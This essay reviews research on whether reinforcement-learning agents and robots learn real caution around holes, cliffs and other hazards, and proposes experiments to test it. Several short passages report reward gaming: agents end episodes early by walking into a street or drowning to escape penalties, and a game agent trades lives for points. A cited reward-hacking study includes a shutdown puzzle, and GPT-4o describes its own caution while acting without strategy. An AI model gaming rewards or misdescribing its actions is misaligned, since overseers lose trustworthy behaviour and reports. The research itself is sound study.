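They ran each method five times for 1,000 episodes, with a limit of 150 steps per episode. The last column below is calculated from their results. The agents almost never reached the object, so nearly every episode ended either at the time limit or in the street. An average length of 115 steps therefore means that at least 23% of episodes ended in the street, and more if the agents didn't enter it immediately.

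| Method | Average episode length | Average fear signal per episode | Average task reward | Minimum share of episodes that ended in the street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 115 | 0 | 0 | 23% |
| Fear of single images | 61 | −29.6 | 0.000 | 59% |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | −6.2 | 0.001 | 14% |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | −3.6 | 0.000 | 10% |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | −9.5 | 0.001 | 28% |

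With the two lower thresholds, agents lasted 12% and 18% longer than with PPO alone. This suggests they avoided the street more often, although the differences are modest compared with the reported spread of 7 to 11 steps. With the highest threshold, episodes were slightly shorter than with no fear signal.

None of the methods solved the task. Under Farama's formula, an average reward of 0.001 corresponds to about one success in a thousand episodes. Sanchez and colleagues describe a steeper deduction for time, which would make late successes worth less, so the true number of successes could be somewhat higher. For comparison, they cite an earlier method that averaged 0.769, but it started from a policy that could already do the task.

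Fear of single images was meant to keep the agent out of the street, but it made matters worse. The agent lost about 0.49 per step on average, wherever it went, so its best option was to end the episode quickly by walking into the street. Animal-AI's per-step penalty would create the same incentive beside an unpenalised hole, but a much weaker one.

Agents with the highest threshold received more of the fear signal than those with lower thresholds, even though a high threshold should trigger it least often. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the large variation in the signal to random starting positions, since an agent that starts near the street receives more of it. The agents may also have learned too little from a signal limited to the most obvious danger, and so kept returning to places where it was strongest.

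The lowest threshold had a different drawback. In one run, the agent moved to a spot where nothing triggered the fear signal. Sanchez and colleagues compare this to generalised anxiety disorder, in which people may come to associate danger with irrelevant features of a situation. More simply, the agent learned from the fear signal where not to go, but had no guidance on where the object was. They attribute this to PPO's weak exploration, and a better exploration method might make the fear signal more useful.

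The method also still requires dangerous experience. Someone has to record an agent approaching the street, and the agents entered it in at least a tenth of training episodes. That would be too often for a robot that could be destroyed by its first mistake.

### Mice and agents in the same maze

Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, compared reinforcement-learning agents with mice, which inherit some caution. The researchers put eight mice in a hexagonal arena about 2.75 metres across, with obstacles that blocked the view. The mice had limited access to water outside the experiment, which motivated them to cross the arena to drink. A robot hunted them and released a blast of air when it came within 27.5 centimetres.

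If the robot could see the mouse, it drove towards it. Otherwise it picked a random place that it couldn't see and searched there. The mouse could gain time by hiding, but it couldn't know exactly where the robot would go next.

Han and colleagues then built a simulation of the arena with the same layout and scaled speeds. The simulated mouse earns 1 for reaching the goal without being caught and loses 1 if the predator catches it. Each step represents a quarter of a second. The main agent used TDMPC-2, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. Two other algorithms showed similar behaviour after enough training.

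| Measure | Mice | Standard agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without capture | 86% | About 80% | Not given |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% | Not given |
| Paths that mostly followed walls | About 70% | 0% | Not given |
| Paths with a wait near the start | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average number of steps | 14.04 | 7.09 | 13.89 |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | — | 20.9% | 86.1% |

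Mice and the standard agent had fairly similar success rates but took different routes. Mice often stopped near the entrance, followed the walls and paused behind obstacles, while the standard agent headed almost straight for the goal. Han and colleagues counted a path as waiting if the animal or agent moved less than a tenth of the arena's width in its first six steps. The standard agent never waited in 1,000 paths. It also needed several air blasts before it changed its behaviour, whereas mice avoided the predator after one.

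Han and colleagues describe the agents as risking "death" for marginal gains in efficiency. The average saving was about seven steps, or 1.7 seconds. With their discount factor of 0.995, a reward of 1 is worth 0.966 after 7 steps and 0.932 after 14, so arriving seven steps earlier gains the agent only about 0.03 in discounted reward.

A rough calculation suggests that this wasn't worth the risk, even by the agent's own reward. Suppose that capture ends the episode and takes about as long as reaching the goal. The standard agent then earns

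0.966 × (0.80 − 0.20) ≈ 0.58

on average. An agent with the mice's success rate and speed would earn

0.932 × (0.86 − 0.14) ≈ 0.67.

So if the agent could have matched the mice's success rate by slowing down, the reward didn't favour the faster route. The agent may have failed to learn a better policy.

The reward still gave the agent little reason to be very careful. Han and colleagues set the penalty equal to the reward because an air blast and a drink of water are both mild for a mouse. But mice presumably react to the robot partly as they would to a real predator, which could kill them, while the agent had only the penalty of 1 to learn from.

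#### Two changes to make the agent more careful

Han and colleagues first changed how the agent learned from bad experiences. TDMPC-2 stores past experiences and trains on samples from them. In short experiments, the agent performed best when half of each sample were negative experiences. For longer training, they relied mainly on multiplying the penalties in those experiences by 200. They compare this to the lasting effect of trauma, but it is also much like raising the penalty for capture from 1 to 200. The agent explored more widely and stayed closer to walls, but it still didn't wait at the entrance.

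They next penalised situations in which the choice of action mattered a great deal. The algorithm normally estimates a value Q for taking each action a in a state s. The modified training target is

r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α·Var(Q)]

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. Var(Q) is the variance of the estimates over a wide range of possible actions, and α sets the size of the penalty.

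In a quiet part of the arena, most moves have similar values, so the variance is low. Near the predator, one move may lead to safety and another to capture. If half the estimates were 0.9 and half were −0.9, the variance would be 0.81, and an α of 0.1 would reduce the state's value by about 0.08. The agent learns to avoid such states or to wait before entering them. Multiplying the penalties by 200 makes the variance far larger, and Han and colleagues had to cap it at 1,000 to keep training stable.

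An existing method that penalises any surprising event didn't lead agents to wait, perhaps because it penalised a surprising move to safety in the same way as a surprising move into danger.

With both changes, the agent waited slightly more often than the mice and took about as many steps. The 86.1% overlap measures only whether the agent and the mice visited the same places, not how often or in what order. Han and colleagues also selected the best-performing version of each agent for the comparison. They report that training was unstable and that cautious behaviour appeared only under particular settings.

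More importantly, the paper doesn't report how often the modified agent was caught. The agent moved more like a mouse, but that doesn't show it was safer. Some mouse behaviour may have little to do with the current danger, since mice kept following the walls even after they had mastered the task.

A predator also moves, so waiting can reveal where it is or give it time to leave. An agent might pause near a hole to get a better view, but the hole will not move while it waits. A low rate of waiting would therefore be a poor measure of recklessness around holes, and the distance an agent keeps from the edge would be a better one.

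Han and colleagues ran a few trials with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, in place of the trained agent. The model wrote that it was moving cautiously and staying alert for the unseen predator, but it entered the arena with no apparent strategy. It took evasive action only after seeing the predator.

### Legged robots at gaps

Engineers usually train legged robots to cross gaps, so success rates measure how often the robots cross, and a robot that stops safely at the edge counts as a failure.

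Sometimes a physical gap needs an extra rule to make it a hazard. *TTT-Parkour* (2026) describes a robot that has to cross raised platforms, stakes and narrow beams. Any contact with the ground between them counts as a failure, because otherwise the robot could climb down and walk around the obstacles.

#### Ending the episode and penalising the edge

Training often combines an early end to the episode with a penalty near the edge. *MARG* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used both to train a four-legged robot on gaps, stepping stones and beams. An episode ended when a foot dropped more than 20 centimetres below ground level, when the trunk or hips hit the terrain, or when the robot was stuck for 20 seconds. The foot rule gave the robot a signal before its whole body fell.

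The edge penalty uses nine points, one under the foot and eight around it at distances of 5 to 7 centimetres. When the foot is on the ground, the robot loses reward if any of the surrounding points are over a drop, and the outer points count double. The penalty is small compared with the reward for matching the commanded speed, which can reach 1 per step. Even if all eight surrounding points were over a drop, the robot would lose at most 0.12 per step for that foot.

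The physical robot crossed gaps up to 65 centimetres wide, a plank 18 centimetres wide and beams as narrow as 9 centimetres. Dong and colleagues also trained versions without some of the method's components, and the one without the foothold rewards had the lowest success rate. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the edge penalty, because the foothold rewards also encourage the robot to lift its feet and discourage it from kicking vertical surfaces.

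#### A penalty that mattered only outside the simulator

Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Hiking in the Wild*. They trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, with and without a penalty for placing its feet near edges. In both versions, the episode ended if the robot's torso touched something, its body tilted by more than about 57 degrees or it sank too low. The robot also earned a bonus of 3 for every step it survived, more than the 2 it could earn for matching its commanded forward speed. Training without the edge penalty therefore still strongly discouraged falling.

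To apply the penalty, the software finds sharp edges in the terrain and places a set of points inside each of the robot's feet. The penalty is

4 × Σ d(v + 0.001)

where d is how far a point reaches into the region around an edge, v is the point's speed, and the sum covers all the points. With distances in metres, a point 2 centimetres inside the region costs 0.04 at a speed of half a metre per second, but almost nothing at rest. The robot therefore loses most of this reward when it lands or scrapes its foot near an edge.

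Zhu and colleagues tested each version with 1,000 simulated robots and then ran ten hardware trials on each type of terrain.

| Terrain | Edge penalty in training? | Success in simulation | Average share of the foot supported in simulation | Success on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep gap | Yes | 100% | 84% | 8 of 10 |
| Deep gap | No | 99.94% | 21% | 3 of 10 |
| Stairs down | Yes | 99.95% | 67% | 10 of 10 |
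| Stairs down | No | 99.82% | 50% | 6 of 10 |
| Stairs up | Yes | 100% | 77% | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs up | No | 100% | 68% | 8 of 10 |

In simulation, the edge penalty barely changed how often robots crossed the gap. Robots without it crossed nearly every time, but with only about a fifth of the foot on solid ground. Zhu and colleagues explain that robots learn to save effort by taking shorter steps, which often land on the nearest edge. They can still cross this way in the simulator because its contact physics is simplified, but a real robot's foot may slip.

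This is evidence that a physical hazard is not automatically realistic. The robot learned from the simulated gap where it could step without falling in the simulator, but some of those footholds failed in the real world. An artificial penalty corrected much of the error.

With only ten trials per condition, a difference as large as 8 successes against 3 would occur about 7% of the time even if the penalty had no effect. But the penalty helped on all three terrains, and agents succeeded in 28 of 30 trials with it and 17 of 30 without it. A difference that large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time.

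In simulation, the robot could also cross the gap without seeing it. Zhu and colleagues trained another version with no depth camera, and it crossed in 68% of trials, compared with 100% with the camera. The version without a camera couldn't detect the gap in advance, so its ordinary gait must have carried it across. A success rate well above zero is therefore weak evidence that a robot has learned to recognise a gap.

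The camera image was only 32 by 18 pixels, which was enough for the robot to choose its next few steps but would be too coarse to show a distant hole clearly. The robot also received a history of recent images. In physical tests, it crossed gaps up to 50 centimetres wide.

#### When falling counts as success

How far a robot can see limits the gaps it can cross. *Acrobotics* (2025) describes a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, that scored about 90% or better on every obstacle except climbing up, at 95% of the difficulty used in training. Its map of the ground extended about 90 centimetres ahead, and performance on gaps dropped at around that width. When the far side of a gap is beyond the map, the robot can't distinguish the gap from the edge of a platform. If it detects the far side late, it may also be moving too slowly to jump.

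The same paper compares this policy with one trained by an earlier method, Extreme Parkour. At the highest difficulties, the Extreme Parkour policy seemed to do better at getting down from boxes and stairs, but it tended to jump or fall off them. If a test counts only whether the robot reaches the bottom, an uncontrolled fall can score as well as a careful descent.

Zhu and colleagues' rewards favour crossing even more directly. During training, their robot loses reward if it is commanded to move faster than 0.3 metres per second but moves at less than half the commanded speed. The program also chooses destinations that the robot should be able to reach. This prevents the robot from earning reward by standing still or spinning in place, but it also means training includes no gaps that the robot ought to refuse. A robot trained this way has had no practice at refusing a gap it judges too wide,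 as the infants in Adolph's experiments could.

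## Does avoiding a hazard show that an agent has learned caution?

Avoidance alone doesn't show caution. An observer can count how often an agent reaches its goal, or tries to, without entering the hazard, but has to infer caution because it is a disposition. A cautious agent keeps a margin from danger, widens it when its own control becomes less reliable, and does so even with hazards it hasn't met before. An agent can stay out of the hazards it is tested on without having any of these habits.

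### Other explanations for a clean record

| Explanation | Change that would expose it | What the agent would then do |
|---|---|---|
| It avoids one colour | Recolour the hazard | Walk into it |
| It has memorised a route | Move the hazard slightly | Follow the old route into it |
| It controls its body precisely | Make the body less reliable | Keep to the edge and fall |
| It hardly moves | Remove the hazard | Still fail to reach the food |
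| It has been lucky | Run more trials | Fall eventually |

An agent that achieves very little can look safe if researchers count only safety violations. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) rewarded a simulated robot for running fast, but counted each step above about 3.2 metres per second as a violation. PPO, an algorithm which doesn't account for the limit, averaged about 7,400 violations in total. An algorithm that kept replaying old experience averaged only about 670, but it also earned only a quarter of PPO's reward. Coursey and colleagues attributed its low count largely to slow learning, because a robot that hasn't learned to run fast stays under the limit. In another benchmark, a robot arm had to do jobs such as pressing a button without tipping over a coffee mug. The safest method by the benchmark's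 measure completed about 1% of the jobs.

An agent can also behave safely because it has misunderstood the situation. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of small grid puzzles without explaining the goals or rules. In one puzzle, a tile marked "I" may shut the agent down, and the safe behaviour is to accept the shutdown. Of the four models, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best safety score. But its written reasoning showed that it mistook the tile for an item to collect, walked onto it, and concluded after the shutdown that it must have picked the item up.

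### Cliff walking

A standard exercise from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* shows how two agents can face the same penalty for entering a hazard but keep different distances from it. Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking* is a software version. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start in the bottom-left corner, the goal in the bottom-right, and a cliff in the ten cells between them. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1. Stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start, and the episode continues until the agent reaches the goal. The textbook exercise does not discount rewards.

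The textbook compares two algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in cell s. Both usually choose the action with the highest estimate, but pick a direction at random 10% of the time in order to explore. After each step, they nudge the old estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

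Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

where r is the reward and s′ is the next cell. Sarsa's name comes from the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, state, action.

The two targets differ most beside the cliff. Q-learning values an edge cell as if the agent will make the best move from there, so it rates the cell highly. Sarsa sometimes uses the estimate for a random step over the edge, which is about −100. This happens on one visit in 40, because a tenth of moves are random and a quarter of those go down. On average, it lowers the estimate by 2 to 3 points for every edge cell the agent still has to cross.

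An agent that walks along the edge passes through ten cells directly above the cliff. Its chance of falling on one crossing is about

1 − (1 − 0.1/4)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22.

After a fall the agent has to start again and may fall again, so it averages about 0.29 falls per episode. The table gives rough figures for three routes, assuming an agent that slips downwards climbs back at once. The figures exclude the start cell, where a random step to the right leads into the cliff whichever route the agent prefers.

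| Route | Steps without slips | Chance of a fall per crossing | Average penalty from falls per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | 22% | 29 |
| One row higher | 15 | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| Top row | 17 | Under 0.1% | Close to 0 |

Taking two extra steps therefore avoids a loss of almost 30 points. Sarsa learns a path through the upper part of the grid, while Q-learning learns the route along the edge, occasionally falls, and collects less reward during training.

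The penalty is −100 for both agents, so it can't explain the difference between them. Sarsa stays back from the edge because its value estimates account for its own random moves. If the designers gradually reduce those moves to zero, Sarsa also ends up on the edge.

Suppose instead that the designers train both agents with random moves and switch these off for the test. Then neither agent falls, and only their distance from the cliff differs. Even with random moves left on, the edge-walker has a 47% chance of completing three crossings without a fall.

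Sarsa has part of what caution requires. It keeps a margin from the cliff, and it would learn a different one if its moves became less reliable, but only after relearning its estimates, probably by falling several more times. Its table also covers only the cells of this grid, so its estimates don't apply to a cliff anywhere else.

### From random moves to unsteady legs

A four-legged agent makes two kinds of errors. Some come from the training algorithm, which varies the agent's actions to explore, as in cliff walking. Others come from the body, for instance when a foot lands badly or a joint doesn't reach its target.

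Q-learning ignores only the first kind. In Gymnasium's slippery version of the cliff, each move goes with equal probability in the intended direction or one of the two perpendicular ones, according to EnvPool's *toy text* documentation. An agent heading right along the edge therefore has a one-in-three chance of falling at every step. Q-learning should learn to stay away here, because the slips are part of the environment and affect every action it considers. An agent beside the cliff can avoid falling by aiming upwards, since it can then slip only left or right.

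PPO learns from the actions the agent takes, including exploratory ones, so like Sarsa it should learn a margin that allows for both kinds of errors. That margin suits the body the agent trained with. If a real robot slips more than its simulated version, as Zhu and colleagues' humanoid probably did at the edges of gaps, the margin will be too small, however large the penalty for falling was.

The agent can only widen its margin in response to worse control if it can detect that its control has worsened. The creature in Articulated Animal AI senses its joint angles, so a weak leg would show up as a difference between the angle it commanded and the angle it reached. The policy would need a memory of its recent commands to detect this difference. It would probably also need training with legs of varying strength to learn to stay further from holes when a leg is weak.

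Leike, Martic and colleagues ran a related test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the set of puzzles that Çağatan and Zhao later adapted. An agent earns 50 points for reaching some gold and can pick up another 5 by drinking a flask of whisky on the way. After drinking, it moves at random 90% of the time. Rainbow, an agent that uses an advanced form of Q-learning, drank the whisky, but the same agent with a Sarsa update learned to walk around it. Q-learning estimates the value of drinking as if the agent could then walk to the gold sober, even though it will mostly move at random.

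The choice of algorithm matters a little less than this suggests. Leike and colleagues mention that Rainbow quickly learns to avoid the whisky when its target uses the next three rewards instead of one, because the target then includes rewards from some of the drunken steps the agent actually took.

### Forgetting a danger that no longer happens

In cliff walking, the agent stores a separate estimate for each action in each cell, so it keeps the estimate for a dangerous step even if it never takes that step again. An agent with a camera needs a neural network, which uses the same weights for all situations. Training on new experience changes these weights and can erase what the network learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

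In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues argued that an agent's success at avoiding danger can be temporary. They first posted the work in 2016, when the deep Q-network (DQN) was a leading method. A DQN performs Q-learning with a neural network, typically trained on samples from a buffer of recent experience. Once the agent avoids disasters, it stops producing examples of them, and the old examples eventually drop out of the buffer. The network's value estimates for dangerous actions can then drift upwards until the agent tries them again. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it disappears from the buffer along with the disaster. Even if the buffer keeps everything, disasters make up an ever smaller share of the training data.

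They demonstrated the problem with a game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 each turn, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward each turn equals the position, so it increases as the player moves right, up the hill. If the player moves past 1, it falls off and the episode ends.

The game is easy to play well. A player that went right below 0.9 and left above it would earn about 0.9 a turn and fall less than once in a million turns. The DQN learned a good policy at first, but after further training it always went right. A player that does this from the middle of the hill falls after about 50 turns.

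#### The intrinsic fear method

Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that the agent is within a few steps of a catastrophe.

1. When a catastrophe happens, the program stores the last few states before it in a danger buffer. The designers choose the number of states, called the fear radius. Earlier states from the episode go into a safe buffer.
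2. The fear model trains on equal numbers of examples from the two buffers. Catastrophes are rare enough that the program can keep every danger state.
3. The DQN's target becomes

r + the highest Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where F(s′) is the estimated probability of danger in the next state and λ, the fear factor, sets how much it counts.

In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. The method also did far better than an ordinary DQN at Cart-Pole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart. A radius of 5 worked only sometimes in Cart-Pole, because the pole could no longer be saved five steps before it fell, so Lipton and colleagues increased the radius to 20.

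The results on three Atari games were more mixed. Agents with fear earned more reward in all three. In Asteroids they also lost fewer lives, but in Seaquest they died about as often as agents without fear. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agent may have found a strategy that sacrifices lives for points. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, but the agent with fear learned quickly.

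Forgetting may not fully explain why the ordinary agents failed. Lipton and colleagues also trained the DQN more often on its past catastrophes, which should have reduced forgetting, but its performance did not improve. The fear model both preserves the memory of catastrophes and warns of them several steps ahead, and the researchers conclude that the warning is necessary.

They also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, fear lowers the agent's average reward by at most the fear factor λ times the probability that the best policy is in the danger zone. With a fear factor of 0.5 and a probability of 2%, the limit is 0.01. With a factor of 40, it is 0.8, which is most of the maximum reward. The guarantee is therefore weak when the best route runs beside a hazard, as on Animal-AI's narrow bridge.

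#### Later work on fear and forgetting

The fear model still has to learn from catastrophes, which is why Sanchez and colleagues taught fear from recorded examples instead.

Other researchers have studied how strong the warning should be. In an experiment in *Look Before You Leap* (2021), stronger penalties right next to the danger reduced catastrophes during training but made the task harder to learn. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a softer approach, in which the algorithm keeps average fear below a chosen level. The car can pass through a high-fear situation but can't stay in one for long.

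Forgetting remains a problem for newer algorithms. Coursey and colleagues changed the robot arm's job every two million steps but kept the rule about the coffee mug the same. When the job changed from turning a tap to pressing a button, an algorithm designed to respect safety limits suddenly broke the rule much more often. The unfamiliar movements could explain this the first time. But violations jumped again when the button job returned, which is better evidence of forgetting.

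One remedy, elastic weight consolidation, discourages changes to network weights that mattered for earlier tasks. On the running robot, adding it to PPO reduced the total safety cost only from about 7,400 to 6,400, presumably because PPO had never learned to stay under the speed limit, so there was no safe behavior to preserve. When Coursey and colleagues also subtracted the safety cost from the reward, the total cost fell to about 390, and the robot earned about a fifth less reward than with PPO alone. On the robot arm, the combined method avoided the spike in violations but completed only 14% of jobs, compared with 85% for the algorithm that forgot.

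*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) documents that language models, too, can lose the ability to solve some problems during reinforcement learning. Replaying their earlier successes helps them keep that ability. This result concerns solved problems rather than avoided dangers, so it doesn't conflict with Lipton and colleagues' failure to fix the DQN by replaying catastrophes.

### Tests that would reveal caution

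#### Moving or disguising the hazard

The simplest way to expose a memorised route is to move the hazard. In one of Leike and colleagues' puzzles, the agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and the test shifts the bridge up or down by one cell. Two standard agents, Rainbow and A2C, averaged returns of −72.5 and −78.5 after the shift, when about 40 was possible. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

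Leike and colleagues describe two ways to pass the test. The agent could watch for the lava and react to it, which would show that it recognises the hazard. It could also learn the route that stays furthest from the lava in training, which would show that it keeps a margin and would protect it from small changes that it doesn't notice.

A failed test is also ambiguous. Çağatan and Zhao tested four language models from 2025 on the lava puzzle, and their average scores ranged from −7 to −55. These models hadn't trained on the original layout, so they couldn't have memorised a route through it. GPT-5-mini correctly identified the lava as dangerous, but in one episode it misjudged its position as lined up with the gap when it was directly below a lava tile. The same four models scored close to the maximum on a puzzle that involved avoiding water on an island.

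In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Bumping into a wall for a whole episode looks more like lost skill. Çağatan and Zhao found a closer example when they trained smaller language models on the island puzzle. Most of these models learned to head for the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal, since both end the episode. Drowning early also avoided further step penalties. The models moved purposefully towards the wrong target, but because of the training itself rather than a change of setting.

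Recolouring tests whether the agent relies on a colour. A harmless lookalike, such as a hole under a sheet of glass, tests whether the agent can tell a real danger from something that only looks dangerous. People sometimes fail this kind of test. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues cite an experiment in which some adults avoided a trap on top of a tube, where nothing could fall into it. So an agent may understand holes and still avoid the glass.

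#### Unfamiliar hazards and slowing down

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) defines the problem as behaving cautiously in new situations without being told what is safe. In the paper's first task, an agent sees handwritten digits and earns 1 for choosing the right label. An eleventh action always earns 0.25. The agent then sees pictures of clothing, for which no label is correct, so the sensible choice is the eleventh action, but an ordinary agent chose it less than 2% of the time.

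Their own method trains 2,000 networks on the same digits from different random starting points. The networks' predictions agree for digits but differ for clothing. The algorithm repeatedly draws a sample of networks and improves the policy against those that predict the lowest reward for it. The most pessimistic version chose the eleventh action for 89% of clothing pictures when it prepared a separate policy for each picture, and for 29% when it used one policy for all of them.

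The driving task comes closer to a physical hazard. A car earns 1 for each space it moves forward and loses twice its speed if it hits an obstacle. It can see two spaces ahead but travel three spaces per step, so it can hit an obstacle before seeing it. During training, obstacles appear only in the ditches beside the road. In the test, they also appear on the road. Ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed. The more pessimistic agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds.

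Mohammedalamen and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly where each action will take it and is unsure only about the reward. An unfamiliar coloured floor creates this kind of uncertainty. With an unfamiliar hole, the agent is also unsure what will happen to its body, a problem they leave for later work.

They also found that an agent needs enough ordinary experience before it can be cautious. When they trained the networks on 1% of the digits and added some noise to the rewards, pessimism no longer made the agents choose the eleventh action more often, because the agents hadn't seen enough examples to learn that that action was reliable. This resembles Adolph's view that infants learn about edges from ordinary movement on safe ground.

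A designer could instead give novelty itself a negative value, as *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) does with a theoretical agent. Such an agent might stop at a new kind of hole, but it might also stop at a new carpet, so a test of caution needs to include some unfamiliar objects that are harmless.

#### A worse body and a better reward

An experimenter could make an agent's body less reliable and check whether its choices change accordingly, as Adolph did with toddlers in lead-weighted packs. Coursey and colleagues did part of this by removing one of the running robot's legs, but the hazard they used was a fixed speed limit, which doesn't depend on the body's condition. A test of caution would have to expose the robot to a hazard that the damage made more dangerous, such as a gap.

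Placing rewards near the edge tests whether the agent weighs danger against gain. Suppose the cliff-walking agent is following the route one row above the edge, and an edge cell contains a coin worth 6. Fetching the coin takes two extra steps and one risky move, for an average penalty of a little under 5, so the agent should fetch it. If 40% of its moves were random instead of 10%, the average penalty would be about 13, and it should leave the coin alone. An agent that fetches the coin at both error rates isn't taking its own errors into account, and one that fetches it at neither may simply avoid the edge.

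In all these tests, researchers should record how close the agent comes to the edge and how fast it is moving when it gets there, because a count of falls can't distinguish between agents that never fall.

### A matched experiment

Researchers could find out which part of a hazard matters by keeping the same four-legged body and arena and switching the penalty, the termination and the drop on or off separately, which gives eight versions.

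| Version | Penalty | Ends the episode | Drop | Closest hazard described so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Glass over the visual cliff |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Hot zone, but with a single charge |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Street in *Sidewalk* |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Death zone |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Hole that traps the agent |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | Trap with a penalty |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | Unpenalised hole that ends the episode |
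| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Death zone at the foot of a platform |

All eight versions should look like the same hole. In the versions without a drop, an invisible sheet covers the hole and supports the agent's weight. The agent's raycasts have to pass through the sheet, or the agent could detect it.

If the episode ended the moment the agent crossed the edge, the drop would have no time to affect the agent, and version 7 would be almost the same as version 3. The program could instead apply the penalty when the centre of the body crosses the edge and end the episode 20 steps later, with the food placed too far away to reach in that time.

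The hazards should also reduce the agent's return by similar amounts, or a difference between them might only reflect the size of the loss. Suppose the food is worth 1 and is 100 steps beyond the edge, there is no per-step penalty, and the discount factor is 0.99. Losing the food then reduces the return by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With a hazard penalty of 0.37, versions 2, 3 and 5 reduce the return equally for an agent that would otherwise be certain of reaching the food. Leaving out the per-step penalty also removes the incentive to jump into a hole to end the episode.

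Every agent would start from the same policy, trained to walk on ground without holes. The researchers would then train perhaps ten agents on each version and test each agent 100 times with exploration switched off. An agent that never fell in 100 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

Next, each agent would face the other seven versions without further training. All the holes look the same, so the agent can't tell beforehand which one it is facing. Its approach shouldn't change, but the result might. An agent trained on a covered hole can let a foot stray over the edge without consequences, as long as the centre of its body stays outside. At a real hole, that foot would have nothing beneath it. Moving the agent from a covered hole to a real one would directly test whether a penalty floor prepares it for a drop.

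The researchers would then change the hole's colour and shape, weaken one of the agent's legs, place food near the edge, and add unfamiliar but harmless objects.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Agents often avoid version 1 | Something other than the consequences keeps them away, such as the hole's appearance or a reluctance to move |
| Agents trained on versions 2, 3 and 5 avoid holes equally well and keep the same distance | The size of the loss matters more than its physical form |
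| Agents trained without a drop fall into real holes, while those trained with one rarely do | Physical holes teach foot placement that penalty floors don't |
| Only agents trained with a drop keep further away when a leg is weak | Physical holes teach agents to take their own bodies into account |
| Agents avoid the original hole but walk into a trench | They have learned the look of one hazard |
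| Agents slow down at new hazards but soon walk past harmless objects | They show caution in the full sense |

If an agent with a weak leg didn't widen its margin, that would need a further check, because the agent may never have had a weak leg in training. A second set of agents should therefore train with legs of varying strength. If those trained on holes learned to adjust and those trained on penalty floors didn't, that would strongly support Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz's preference for holes.

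The researchers should also repeat the experiment with an algorithm based on Q-learning. In cliff walking, the choice of algorithm alone determined whether the agent kept away from the edge, and it could matter more here than the penalty, the termination or the drop.
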